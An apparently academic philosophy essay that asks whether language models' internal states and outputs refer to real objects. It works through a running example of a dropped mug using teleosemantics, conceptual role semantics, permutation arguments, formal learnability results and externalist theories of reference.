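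Human goals can guide selection without making the resulting content depend on human interpretation. Breeders chose dogs that were good at herding, but a sheepdog's perception of a sheep doesn't depend on how a breeder interprets the dog. This suggests a reply to the further objection that the judges' goals make the content derived, as the owners' goals do for the coin-checker. In a comment on the 2026 summary, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a network then differs from a simple industrial controller, which engineers also tune until it works. Defenders can accept that some controllers have states with very simple content, because they don't claim that content brings understanding.

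### When training rewards only prediction

The argument from pre-training starts from the claim that compression should favour internal states that track the situation a text is about over states that store wordings. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is most plausible where strict rules link the text to the situation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Its states for "mine", "yours" and "empty" squares developed because they helped it make these predictions, so their function is to carry information about the board.

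They also point out that text contains many implicit tasks. A model can often infer a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as matching colour names to their red, green and blue values. The correct values for "cyan" depend on a fact about colour. They suggest that in such cases the model may be working towards a standard that goes beyond language, even though training rewarded only prediction.

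Othello is less helpful for the mug case than it seems. A program generated the training games, so no physical discs were involved. The position on the board also determines which moves can legally follow, now and later. A state about the board and a state about possible continuations of the transcript would therefore succeed and fail in the same cases. A state about the mug and a state about the text can succeed in different cases, and pre-training then rewards whichever predicts the text. A network that represents the mug as broken, as the boy's letter claims, will predict his description of the pieces better than one that represents it as possibly in his bag.

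Defenders can reply that lies are a minority, and that the breakage state is useful across the corpus because most writers know how mugs behave. This reply is fair for mugs in general but weaker for particular mugs, because many of the mugs that break in print are fictional. Pre-training may therefore favour content such as "china breaks on hard floors" over content about the condition of any actual mug.

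A match between the structure of a network's internal states and the structure of the world isn't enough to show that those states are about the world. Suppose the network's vectors for rubber, wood, china and glass lie in order of brittleness. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a match gives the vectors content about the world only if the network uses the match to succeed at its tasks. It considers such content a real empirical possibility for text-based models.

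The philosopher Fintan Mallory adds in *Representation in LLMs* that relations between vectors represent relations between things only if some operation in the network uses the relations between the vectors. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that compare vectors with one another, can use the distances between them. Older recurrent networks compress everything into one running state and have no operation for comparing word vectors, so they would not use any order among those vectors.

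The state might also fit none of the table's columns. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network could divide the world quite differently from people. For example, the breakage state might respond to anything that leads to an apology, including smashed mugs, spilled wine and forgotten birthdays. A probe trained only on broken and unbroken crockery wouldn't reveal this.

### Reasons to think it is about text

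Patrick Butlin applied similar reasoning to GPT-3 in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). He argues that language models can't understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. He is more optimistic about chatbots with tasks outside language, such as sorting patients by urgency. A shop's chatbot that decides which parcels need padding would be similar. If the shop keeps the versions whose parcels arrive intact, unbroken mugs become part of the standard for the chatbot's success. On this view, a text interface doesn't prevent understanding, as long as something outside the text determines whether the system has done well.

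Word embeddings are a useful test because their training is simple. Word2Vec, one of the first widely used methods for producing them, gives each word a single vector and adjusts the vectors to help predict which words occur near one another. It has no attention heads or post-training. Mallory discussed Word2Vec in a lecture announced in Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, which also covers the debate over whether an artefact's function depends on its designers' intentions.

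If function comes from training alone, the vector for "mug" seems to have the function of carrying information about the word's neighbours. Its closeness to the vector for "cup" reflects a fact about the objects, but training would not penalise closeness that misled people about crockery as long as it predicted the neighbouring words. If designers' intentions also count, a company that built the vectors for a shop's search engine might give them a function concerning crockery. Their content would then be derived from the company's intentions, unless the company also selected vectors by whether customers found the right mugs.

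Quentin Ruyant reaches a verdict about whole language models from the philosophy of scientific models and maps. Someone who tries to find her way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map. It hasn't become a bad map of Brussels. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant (2025) concludes from such cases that a model represents whatever the norms for its use make it appropriate to draw conclusions about. He gives three reasons why this isn't the world in the case of language models:

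- Many tokens are fragments of words, such as the "und", "es" and "ired" that some models use for "undesired", and a fragment of a word doesn't stand for a part of a thing.
- Engineers train the models on texts. If they had wanted a model of the world, they would have used data about the world directly.
- Their makers call them models of language.

Ruyant concludes that each language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production. The model's makers define this class when they choose and clean the training texts and when they fine-tune the model. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction in which the user imagines how a suitable exchange would go.

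The three reasons are not equally strong. The reason about tokens concerns the units that enter the network, but the breakage state forms later, from many tokens together. Similarly, the word "mug" can stand for mugs even though the letter "m" doesn't stand for part of one. The reason about names is weak, and the reason about training data assumes that a model can represent only the kind of thing its data consists of.

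Ruyant asks what people may properly use the whole model to learn about, and the answer could differ from what an internal state is about. A weather service's computer might represent the weather to its users while one of its circuits represents the temperature of its own processor. Ruyant's norms also involve mugs themselves, because he includes factual constraints among those that define appropriate text, and makers who reward accuracy treat a false sentence about mugs as inappropriate. Since the makers' standard depends partly on the facts, his suggestion that confabulation is not a defect is hard to accept.

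*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) expresses the text view with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them. In its diagram, an arrow for experience runs from a person's situation to the world. The person can also reach propositions about the world by reading. The route through a language model goes from the person's situation to a prompt, through the network to an output, and from the output to propositions. This route has no arrow for experience, and a human reader has to supply the last step by interpreting the output.

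Under one definition, a model's answer is sound in a situation h if P<sub>AI</sub>(h) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(h). This means that every proposition a reader gets from the answer is one a well-informed person could get from reliable sources. If the sources establish only that the mug broke, and the answer adds that its handle survived, the answer contains a hallucination, even if the handle did survive.

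Floridi and colleagues hold that a language model learns patterns in how people describe the world, not patterns in the world itself. In reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, they argue that even if some internal states track features of the world, this tracking depends on connections that human writers made. On their view, the model inherits the results of grounding but cannot ground anything itself.

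The diagram doesn't show that the network's internal states lack content of their own, because it deliberately leaves out the network's internal workings and assigns interpretation to the reader from the start. The contrast with people is also less sharp than it looks, since the paper's list of ways someone might learn that Paris is the capital of France includes reading documents by other people. One could reply that human readers have some first-hand experience to build on, but then the dispute is about whether a system without such experience could think about anything, and the diagram adds no new argument on that question.

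The missing arrow does represent a different limitation. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that having content doesn't give a system the ability to detect and repair new errors. If a woman broke her mug this morning, a text-only network whose training has ended can't get that information unless somebody includes it in the input. The network's internal state could be about mugs even if what happened to this one has no way of correcting it. A model that can run the code it writes and read the error messages can be corrected by the results, but only about code.

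Cojocariu thinks the debate makes no progress because it treats grounding as something language must have, when it is something organisms achieve and language coordinates with. This may be a fair criticism of people who start from the word "cat" and ask how it connects to cats, but it has less force against teleosemantics, which began with the internal states of toads and other animals that have no language.

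### Same numbers, different histories

Donald Davidson's Swampman example, published in 1987, challenges any theory that derives content from history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Swampman walks into a kitchen, picks up a mug and says that it is chipped. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a strict teleosemantic theory his thought is not about the mug. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject such theories.

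*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) mentions a more ordinary difficulty: people think about iPads, although iPads played no part in human evolution. Shea's version can explain this because learning also creates functions. According to Landau and Keren, he accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but he thinks they can acquire it as Swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results.

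Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a similar accident with two networks. Engineers train one normally and give the other random starting parameters, which happen to match the trained network's exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second network's states are about nothing, because they have no causal connection to the world and no selection has set a standard for counting some outputs as right and others as wrong. Even a little further training would begin to supply both the connection and the standard.

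Unlike the accidental network, each copy a company makes of a trained network has its parameters because of the original's training, much as a puppy has a heart because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood. This is true even when the company runs thousands of copies on different machines.

The result is still uncomfortable, because every probe and intervention would give the same readings in both networks. If the breakage state explains why the trained network answers correctly about mugs, it seems to explain the other network's answers just as well. A defender can reply that the state explains how each network arrives at "broke", but not why that answer fits the way mugs behave. The trained network's answer fits because it was trained on what people wrote about mugs, while the other's fits by luck. This is a real difference in explanation, but a critic can accept it and still think that content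 should depend on what a state does now. On Fodor's theory, the two states would have the same content, because asymmetric dependence concerns what would cause a state, whatever its past.

The last case is closer to real research. One network goes through pre-training and post-training, while another goes through only pre-training but, by chance, ends up with identical parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the second network has only the content that pre-training can provide. If the breakage state in the first network gets its content about mugs from rewards for accuracy, the same state in the second lacks that content, even though both networks answer that the mug will break and compute that answer in exactly the same way.

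On these theories, probing and editing cannot show by themselves whether a state is about mugs or about text. Researchers also need to know what the training rewarded and whether those rewards affected that state, and outsiders rarely have such records for commercial models. Anyone who denies that identical networks could differ in content has to look for content in something the networks share, such as the relations among their internal states.

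## Whether relations between words can fix what the words are about

A normally trained network and its accidental twin have different histories, but the relations among their internal states are the same. If those relations gave the states their content, the twins' states would have the same content. That would also strengthen the case that text-only models can represent things in the world, because they learn from relations between words.

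### Meaning as a place in a network

Conceptual role semantics is the view that the meaning of a word or concept lies mainly in its inferences and other relations to other concepts. Ned Block is one of its best-known defenders. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) borrows his example of the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without defining any of them separately. Most people who have learned the equation think meaningfully about force without being able to say what force ultimately is. On this view, "mug" likewise gets its meaning from its links to other concepts, for example that mugs hold hot drinks and that china ones break.

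Piantadosi and Hill use the view against Bender and Koller. Like "Zeus", the phrase "king of San Francisco" has content but refers to nobody, and people can work out where such a king would live. They can also imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, and stamps that intelligent ants make from scent. Nobody learned "postage stamp" by surveying all these cases. People know, roughly, that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that a card could buy stamps.

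These examples show that there is more to meaning than reference, but they don't show that a word's role determines its reference. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it does. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. It is surely relevant to "mug".

Piantadosi and Hill also think that a model's training data and objective can't settle what its words mean. Conceptual role consists in relations between internal states, so researchers have to examine those states. Whether a model can learn the right relations from text alone is then an empirical question, and Piantadosi and Hill are optimistic because human concepts shaped the text, much as gravity shapes the movements of the moon. One of their examples is AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. It never received a zinc ion in training, yet it often arranges a protein correctly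 around the place where the ion belongs. But AlphaFold inferred this from the positions of other atoms in space, so the example leaves open whether a learner can infer physical things from words.

An older difficulty for the view is that no two people have quite the same beliefs about mugs. If the whole role fixes the meaning, a potter and a child mean different things by "mug", and what each of them means changes whenever they learn something new. Piantadosi and Hill accept that meanings change gradually. They point out that "water" already meant something before chemists discovered its composition, and that the discovery enriched this meaning. That is reasonable, but they still need a measure of when two roles are similar enough to count as one meaning. Even Block paired conceptual role with a second factor, the relation between concepts and the world, to explain what a thought is about.

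According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey were split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Structure with a few tethers

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman also thinks that structure fixes most of what words mean, but never all of it. Sloman (2002), in *Getting meaning off the ground*, illustrates this with projective geometry. Two of its axioms are that any two lines meet in exactly one point and that exactly one line joins any two points. Someone could use "line" for points and "point" for lines, and swap "meet in" with "are joined by" to match, and both axioms would still be true. The axioms rule out many interpretations of the two words but leave at least these two.

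Sloman describes two ways to narrow the possible meanings of a set of symbols. One is to add axioms that contain new information. The other is to connect some of the symbols to the world through sensors and action, which he calls tethering. Harnad holds that basic words must get their meaning from perception before definitions can build on them, whereas Sloman holds that a whole structure can come first, with a partly indefinite meaning that a few tethers then make more definite.

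Sloman applies this to people blind from birth. They know by touch that objects have surfaces, and that warmth and texture vary across a surface. Colour also varies across a surface, so he conjectures that they already have most of what they need to understand colour words, which would explain why they can talk freely about colours. A text-only model is worse off, because none of its concepts has a direct link to the world, whereas a blind person's concept of a surface is tethered to the world by touch and movement.

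In Sloman's view, how a system came to exist is irrelevant to describing what it does now, and a system assembled at random, such as the accidental twin, would support the same states as one that evolved.

### Rules for using words

Another approach is to deny that words need links to things. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the symbol grounding problem comes from picturing the mind as a computer that manipulates inner symbols and meaning as a mapping from expressions to objects. He questions both pictures and prefers to see language as a social practice, in which words get their meaning from conventions about correct and incorrect use.

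Gubelmann also extends the octopus story. Suppose the octopus taps a second cable, on which two islanders talk only about how to fight off bears with sticks. It could then give good advice to A without ever having encountered a stick or a bear. Gubelmann argues that if someone still insists that the octopus's words need grounding, the worry is philosophical, because there is no longer a task that the octopus fails.

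The extended story is a good answer to the prediction that the octopus must fail. The appeal to norms is less decisive, because it is hard to state the norms for "mug" without mentioning mugs. A man who asks for the mug can fairly complain if he gets a plate, because the object in his hand is a plate. If the norms cover such cases, they connect words with things, and we have to ask whether a text-only model takes part in the practice. If they cover only which sentences may follow which, they are relations between words, and someone can reinterpret all the words without breaking any norm.

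### Three objects in a kitchen

Suppose that a kitchen contains only a mug, a plate and a spoon. Somebody has dropped the mug and the spoon, and the mug is broken. These sentences are true:

- The mug is broken.
- The spoon was dropped, and it isn't broken.
- The plate wasn't dropped.
- The plate is heavier than the mug.
- Everything brittle that was dropped is broken.

Suppose we keep the sentences but change what the words stand for. "Mug" now refers to the plate, "plate" to the spoon, and "spoon" to the mug. The predicates change in the same way, so a predicate that applied to the mug now applies to the plate.

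| Expression | Usual reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the mug" | the mug | the plate |
| "the plate" | the plate | the spoon |
| "the spoon" | the spoon | the mug |
| "is broken" | true of the mug | true of the plate |
| "was dropped" | true of the mug and the spoon | true of the plate and the mug |
| "is brittle" | true of the mug and the plate | true of the plate and the spoon |
| "is heavier than" | plate over mug, mug over spoon, plate over spoon | spoon over plate, plate over mug, spoon over mug |

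On the swapped reading, "The spoon was dropped, and it isn't broken" is about the mug. It is still true, because "was dropped" now applies to the mug and "is broken" doesn't. "The plate is heavier than the mug" now relates the spoon to the plate, and that pair is one of those listed. The last sentence is true too, because the plate is the only thing that "is brittle" and "was dropped" both apply to, and "is broken" also applies to it.

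The other two sentences also stay true, and so would any other true sentence added to them. If π is a one-to-one swap of objects, a name for a now stands for π(a), and a predicate that was true of a is now true of π(a). Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does anything built from simple sentences with "and", "not" or "every". The text doesn't change, so a network trained on it would end up with the same parameters and the same probability for "broke" under either reading.

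The mathematician Max Newman published an early version of this objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions. Newman replied that we can find relations that give any collection of objects whatever structure we like, provided there are enough objects. If we claim only that some relation with a certain structure exists, we have therefore said little more than how many things there are. Similarly, if only structure matters, the kitchen sentences fit three planets as well as they fit the crockery.

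Hilary Putnam applied the point to reference around 1980, in his model-theoretic argument. He argued that even a complete and perfect theory has many interpretations that make it true, so the truth of our sentences can't determine what our words refer to. AI researchers knew of the difficulty. Sloman, McDermott and colleagues (1983), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols*, accepted that any interesting formal system has infinitely many models, but added that most would fail further conditions on a sound interpretation.

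The swapped reading seems silly, since it makes "is broken" apply to an undamaged plate. The philosopher David Lewis built on this reaction by proposing that, other things being equal, words refer to natural properties and not to arbitrary collections. His proposal is plausible, but it relies on facts about which properties are natural, and those facts are not relations between words. It also doesn't help with Sloman's geometry, where both readings use natural things.

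### What a tether can repair

In the kitchen example, tethering two predicates is enough to fix three names that have no tethers of their own. Suppose that one sensor ties "is broken" to broken things and another ties "was dropped" to dropped things. Only one object in the kitchen is broken, so "The mug is broken" can be true only if "the mug" stands for the mug. The spoon is the only object that somebody dropped without breaking it, so "the spoon" must stand for the spoon, and "the plate" must stand for the remaining object. This is good support for Sloman's idea that a rich structure needs few links.

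If the kitchen had two matching plates on the same shelf, these sentences and tethers still wouldn't determine which was which. And if the mug and the plate are white and the spoon isn't, "is brittle" could mean "is white". A kitchen with more objects would separate those two meanings, but adding objects can't separate properties that always occur together.

The words also have to be actually connected to things, and describing the connection is not enough. Adding the sentence "'Broken' refers to the things that cause people to say 'broken'" doesn't fix what "broken" is about, because a reader can reinterpret "refers" and "cause" along with all the other words, and the sentence will stay true. Putnam made this argument against philosophers who hold that causation fixes reference, complaining that they had only added more theory. They answer that causation fixes reference whether or not anybody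 has a theory about it. That seems right, but it means that something besides relations between words determines what the words are about.

Finally, a sensor that responds to broken mugs also responds to the light from them. Fodor and the teleosemantic theories try to answer whether the tethered word is about the mugs or the light, but tethering presupposes an answer.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that text is already connected to the world through the people who wrote it. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière's similar argument, this could well explain how a text-only model's words are about mugs. But it relies on where the text came from, which the swapped reading leaves out because it keeps only the text. Anyone who accepts this explanation therefore no longer holds that structure alone is enough.

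### What a learner can get from assertions

Mathematical results clarify what text can and can't teach. Bender and Koller had allowed that a program's unit tests might reveal what its code means. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies an idealized version of this, in which a learner can use "assertion queries" to ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. In a language of sums, the answer for "2+6" and "8" is yes.

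A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it is allowed. The sums are strongly transparent, but a language with variables usually isn't, since x can be 3 in one program and 5 in another. To succeed, the learner must compute a representation of each expression using a finite number of queries. A second program, which can't make queries, must then determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

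For strongly transparent languages, a simple method always works. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each has the same value as the expression, and stops at the first that does. It uses that string's position in the list as the representation. In the language of sums, the search stops at "8" for both "2+6" and "5+3", so they get the same representation.

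Without transparency, the learner can fail. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages whose programs compare a written number n with a hidden constant M, which differs between languages and may be infinite. The learner has to represent "n < M" so that the second program can tell, for every n, whether it has the same value as "True". Suppose the learner has asked about values of n up to 1,000, and the two expressions always had the same value. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the expressions differ from n = 1,001 onwards. Asking about more values leaves the same uncertainty about larger ones, so no finite set of queries is enough for every language in the family.

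The impossibility is real but narrow. A person who had to rely on the same queries would also fail, and the definition of success allows no mistakes. If n never exceeded a million, a learner could find where the answers change with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder. English isn't strongly transparent, because "the mug" refers to different mugs in different stories. But the proof shows only that some languages without transparency can't be learned this way, so it doesn't settle whether English can.

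The positive result leaves even a perfect learner open to the permutation objection. A learner that represents "2+6" by the position of the string "8" has recorded which expressions share a value, but not what the value is. If we swapped the values one for one, so that "8" stood for nine and "9" for eight, every query would get the same answer as before.

### Getting entailment from probabilities

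One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "The mug shattered" entails "The mug broke", but not the other way round. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, under certain assumptions about the people who wrote the text, it is possible to work out which sentences entail which from an ideal model's probabilities.

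Their simplest speaker picks at random among the sentences she believes. For example, there might be three equally likely situations, in which the mug has shattered, has snapped in two or is intact. She knows only three sentences, "The mug shattered", "The mug broke" and "There was a mug". All three are true in the first situation, the last two in the second and only the last in the third.

- The chance that she says "The mug shattered" twice is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27.
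- The chance that she says "The mug shattered" and then "The mug broke" is also 1/27. The chances are equal, so the first sentence entails the second.
- The chance that she says "The mug broke" twice is 1/3 × (1/9 + 1/4), or about 0.12.
- The chance that she says "The mug broke" and then "The mug shattered" is 1/27, or about 0.04. These differ, so there is no entailment in this direction.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief, as Paul Grice thought people do, and who gain nothing by repeating what a listener already knows. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

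p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the text stops there. Each side compares saying y with stopping. After "The mug shattered", adding "The mug broke" is as pointless as saying "The mug broke" twice.

The theorem requires the true probabilities of sentences. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing four-word sentences by counting would take about 10<sup>10</sup> sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 was trained on, and that testing ten-word sentences would take about 10<sup>17</sup>. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends partly on how likely people are to say the same thing twice. People rarely do, so an error in that probability adds little to a model's training loss.

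Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. On broad collections of English sentence pairs, it separated entailment from non-entailment better than chance, but entailed sentences were more likely to come next, not less likely as the theory had predicted. Reversed this way, the test generally worked better for models that were better at predicting text. Sentences with "and" or "or" did follow the original theory.

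The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the assumed speakers do. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that already followed from the five before them. These made up 0.24% of the sentences sampled from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from a collection of news stories, while the theory allowed for about 0.001%.

So the probabilities carry information about entailment. But discovering which way to read the test required pairs that people had already labelled, so the test can't yet recover entailment from text alone. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, and each entailment would survive if we swapped the situations that the sentences describe, together with how likely they are.

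Even a perfect entailment test wouldn't show how often dropped mugs break. It would show only that "She dropped the mug" doesn't entail "The mug broke", since some dropped mugs survive. A learner has to infer the frequency from how often people write about each outcome.

### What people leave out

Those frequencies are misleading because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in a 2013 paper on learning facts from text. People rarely write that a dropped mug went down, or that a mug that landed on a cushion stayed intact. They are more likely to write about a mug that broke.

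Suppose people drop 1,000 mugs and 400 break. They report half of the breakages in writing, but only a twentieth of the 600 survivals. The text then describes 200 mugs that broke and 30 that didn't, so 87% of the dropped mugs in the text break, compared with 40% of the real ones. A network that predicts this text perfectly will favour "broke" far more strongly than the real breakage rate justifies.

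More text of the same kind doesn't correct the error. A world in which 87% of dropped mugs break, and people are equally likely to report either outcome, would produce the same proportions in text. To tell the two worlds apart, a learner needs evidence about how people choose what to report. Some text provides this, such as a manufacturer's test results or a remark that the mug had survived yet another fall. A model that learned how these kinds of writing differ from others could correct for the overreporting of breakages, so the true rate is still learnable in principle.

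The corpus study by Merrill and colleagues reduces the problem only slightly. People do restate things that follow from what they have just written, but that isn't the same as stating what every reader already knew.

Reporting bias and the permutation objection are separate problems. A permutation changes what the sentences are about but keeps every one of them true. Reporting bias distorts how often things seem to happen to a subject, without changing what the subject is. A model could have the right breakage rate for whatever "mug" refers to, or a badly wrong rate even if "mug" definitely refers to mugs.

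### Words and pictures with the same shape

Some evidence suggests that the structure of language matches the structure of what people perceive. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, so that words for similar colours lay close together. Other researchers found that language models needed only a few examples of words linked to such a space before they could map the remaining words to it. Researchers can even match the word vectors of two languages, and translate between them, without a starting dictionary.

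Anders Søgaard and his colleagues have made similar comparisons between language models and networks trained on images, and found that the two kinds of vector space are partly alike in shape, more so in larger models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the bolder Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, because the same world produces both the text and the pictures.

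Critics have since questioned how much the networks share. Some similarity measures tend to give higher scores for larger networks, even if the networks' structures are unrelated. The agreement also seems stronger for near neighbours than for the overall arrangement. For example, two networks might both place mugs close to cups but differ in how they place crockery as a whole relative to furniture.

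Suppose the distances between words exactly matched the distances between pictures of the objects they name. In both spaces, mug and plate are 2 units apart, mug and spoon 3, and plate and spoon 4. Three words can be paired with three kinds of picture in six ways, and only the correct one preserves these distances. If all the distances were equal, all six pairings would preserve them. A real vocabulary has thousands of words and is unlikely to be that symmetrical, so the distances alone could rule out nearly every wrong pairing.

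This answers the permutation objection only if we hold the distances between pictures fixed. The swapped reading of the kitchen reinterpreted "is heavier than" along with the names, and a critic can reinterpret "is similar to" in the same way. To resist, we have to say that real similarity is a better candidate than other relations for what the distances between words stand for, which is Lewis's reply again. The reply is more convincing here because the networks' training data reflects resemblance between objects. But the vectors for pictures are representations too, and they connect to mugs only because cameras were pointed at mugs. At best, matching words to pictures extends to the words a connection with objects that the pictures already have.

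Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, describes Søgaard's position as cautious. Søgaard thinks that language models could have access to reference under certain conditions, but that pointing at things remains crucial to understanding language.

A text-only network also has no picture space to compare with its word space, so it can't use the match that a researcher with access to both can see. But the similarity suggests that text supplies many of the relations a system would need, so a few labelled pictures might be enough to attach a large vocabulary to things the system has never seen.

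## Whether the word "mug" refers because people have used it to refer

The swapped reading of the kitchen sentences keeps the text but leaves out who wrote it. English speakers have used "mug" for mugs for centuries, and many philosophers think this history determines what the word refers to, however little a particular speaker knows. If so, "mug" could refer to mugs when a language model produces it, as it does on a warehouse label, even if no state inside the model is about mugs.

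This section is about what the word "mug" picks out, which philosophers call its semantic reference. This can differ from what a speaker has in mind. If a woman mistakes a jug for a mug and says "pass me that mug," she is talking about the jug, but "mug" still refers to mugs.

### Knowing almost nothing about Churchill

An older view was that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. John Searle, who later devised the Chinese room, held a version of this view. Saul Kripke attacked it in lectures he gave in 1970, using examples of speakers whose descriptions are wrong or too vague to single out one person. A man whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein when he says so, and his statement is false. In Kripke's alternative, someone first names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Others learn the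 name and pass it on, and later uses refer to the thing originally named.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for general words. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H<sub>2</sub>O here and to XYZ there. Putnam also described a division of linguistic labour. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but "elm" refers to elms when they say it, because they rely on people who can. He thought that words for artefacts, such as "pencil", work much like "water", so his argument would apply to "mug" too. The view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head is called externalism.

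In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam used an ant to show that likeness isn't enough for reference. The ant, crawling over sand, happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. It has never seen Churchill, and its line doesn't depict him. By contrast, a girl who has only heard Churchill's name and thinks he was a cricketer is mistaken about Churchill, even though she knows almost nothing about him. The name reached her through a chain of speakers going back to people who knew him, whereas the ant would have crawled the same way if he had never lived.

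### Strings with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this contrast to language models. Their ants leave tracks that spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student, texts the same words to a friend after reading them in a one-sentence article. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result, and it is all that Luke has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. The argument then runs:

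1. Luke can refer to Peano because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.
2. A language model that learned from the same sentence received the name with the same history.
3. So if the model belongs to that community, "Peano" in its output refers to Peano.

This answers the objection that a model receives only form and that form can't determine reference. People have used the strings in the model's training data to refer to things, and that history can fix what the strings refer to even if the model, like Luke, has no access to it.

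Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community, although they treat its ordinary-looking conversation as evidence that it does. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably agree that his words refer. His case is a good reply to the view that reference requires senses, but Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so it doesn't show that a system without wants or intentions can refer.

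In the same book as the ant, Putnam considered a machine that converses well but has no senses, and he held that its talk of apples no more refers to apples than the ant's line refers to Churchill. The machine is connected to apples through its programmers, but he thought this connection too weak, partly because the machine would go on talking in the same way if all the apples vanished. That reason seems to rule out too much, because it would also apply to people. They go on talking about Napoleon in the same way although he is dead, and someone who lives far from any orchard might take years to notice that the apples had vanished.

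Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a history of use can't fix reference by itself. All the water people have called "water" contained oxygen, so the word's history connects it to oxygen as much as to H<sub>2</sub>O. Something else must explain why the word refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and not to oxygen. Similarly, nearly every mug in the history of "mug" had a handle, and that history alone doesn't explain why the word refers to mugs and not to handles.

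Ostertag is right that the theory is incomplete, but this objection applies to people as much as to machines. English speakers have already done whatever makes "mug" refer to mugs and not to handles, and a model might inherit the result. His other objection, about how words pass from one user to the next, is harder to answer.

### Passing on a name

Kripke thought that reference requires more than a chain of causes. A person who learns a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to his pet aardvark has not passed on the old name. Ostertag concludes that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, but he doubts both.

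Hattiangadi and Schoubye, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models can't intend to use a word as other people do. On their view, a girl who learns "Peano" from a webpage defers to its author because she acquires a concept from the page, and that concept later explains her use of the name. They think a language model acquires only statistics about tokens. They add that many words have several meanings and need an intention to select one. In British slang, for instance, "mug" can mean a face or a gullible person. A model starts from the same vector for a word whichever meaning fits, so they conclude that nothing in the model settles which meaning the word has in its output. But the vector is the same only when it enters the network. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, and the resulting states can differ between "a mug of tea"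 and "he's no mug".

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that their words refer anyway. He covers names first, then extends the argument to a much wider class that he calls paradigm terms. He sets out the main step in a later reply to a critic, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* A speaker, he argues, needs Kripke's intention only when she adds a name to her vocabulary. After that, it is enough that she doesn't intend something else. The intention ensures that she continues the existing practice, since people are free to start a new one. A language model doesn't have that freedom, because its makers built it to use words as its training texts use them, so it can continue the practice without the intention.

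Koch's proposal is attractive because it explains what the intention was for, but models are less tied to old uses than he suggests. If a user writes that Napoleon is her aardvark, a chatbot may reply that Napoleon probably likes termites. Koch could say that the model is continuing the user's own use of the name. That seems right, but then there are two practices of using the name, one for the emperor and one for the aardvark, and something must determine which one a given output continues. The conversation or the model's internal states may determine this, but the fact that engineers designed the model to continue human usage does not.

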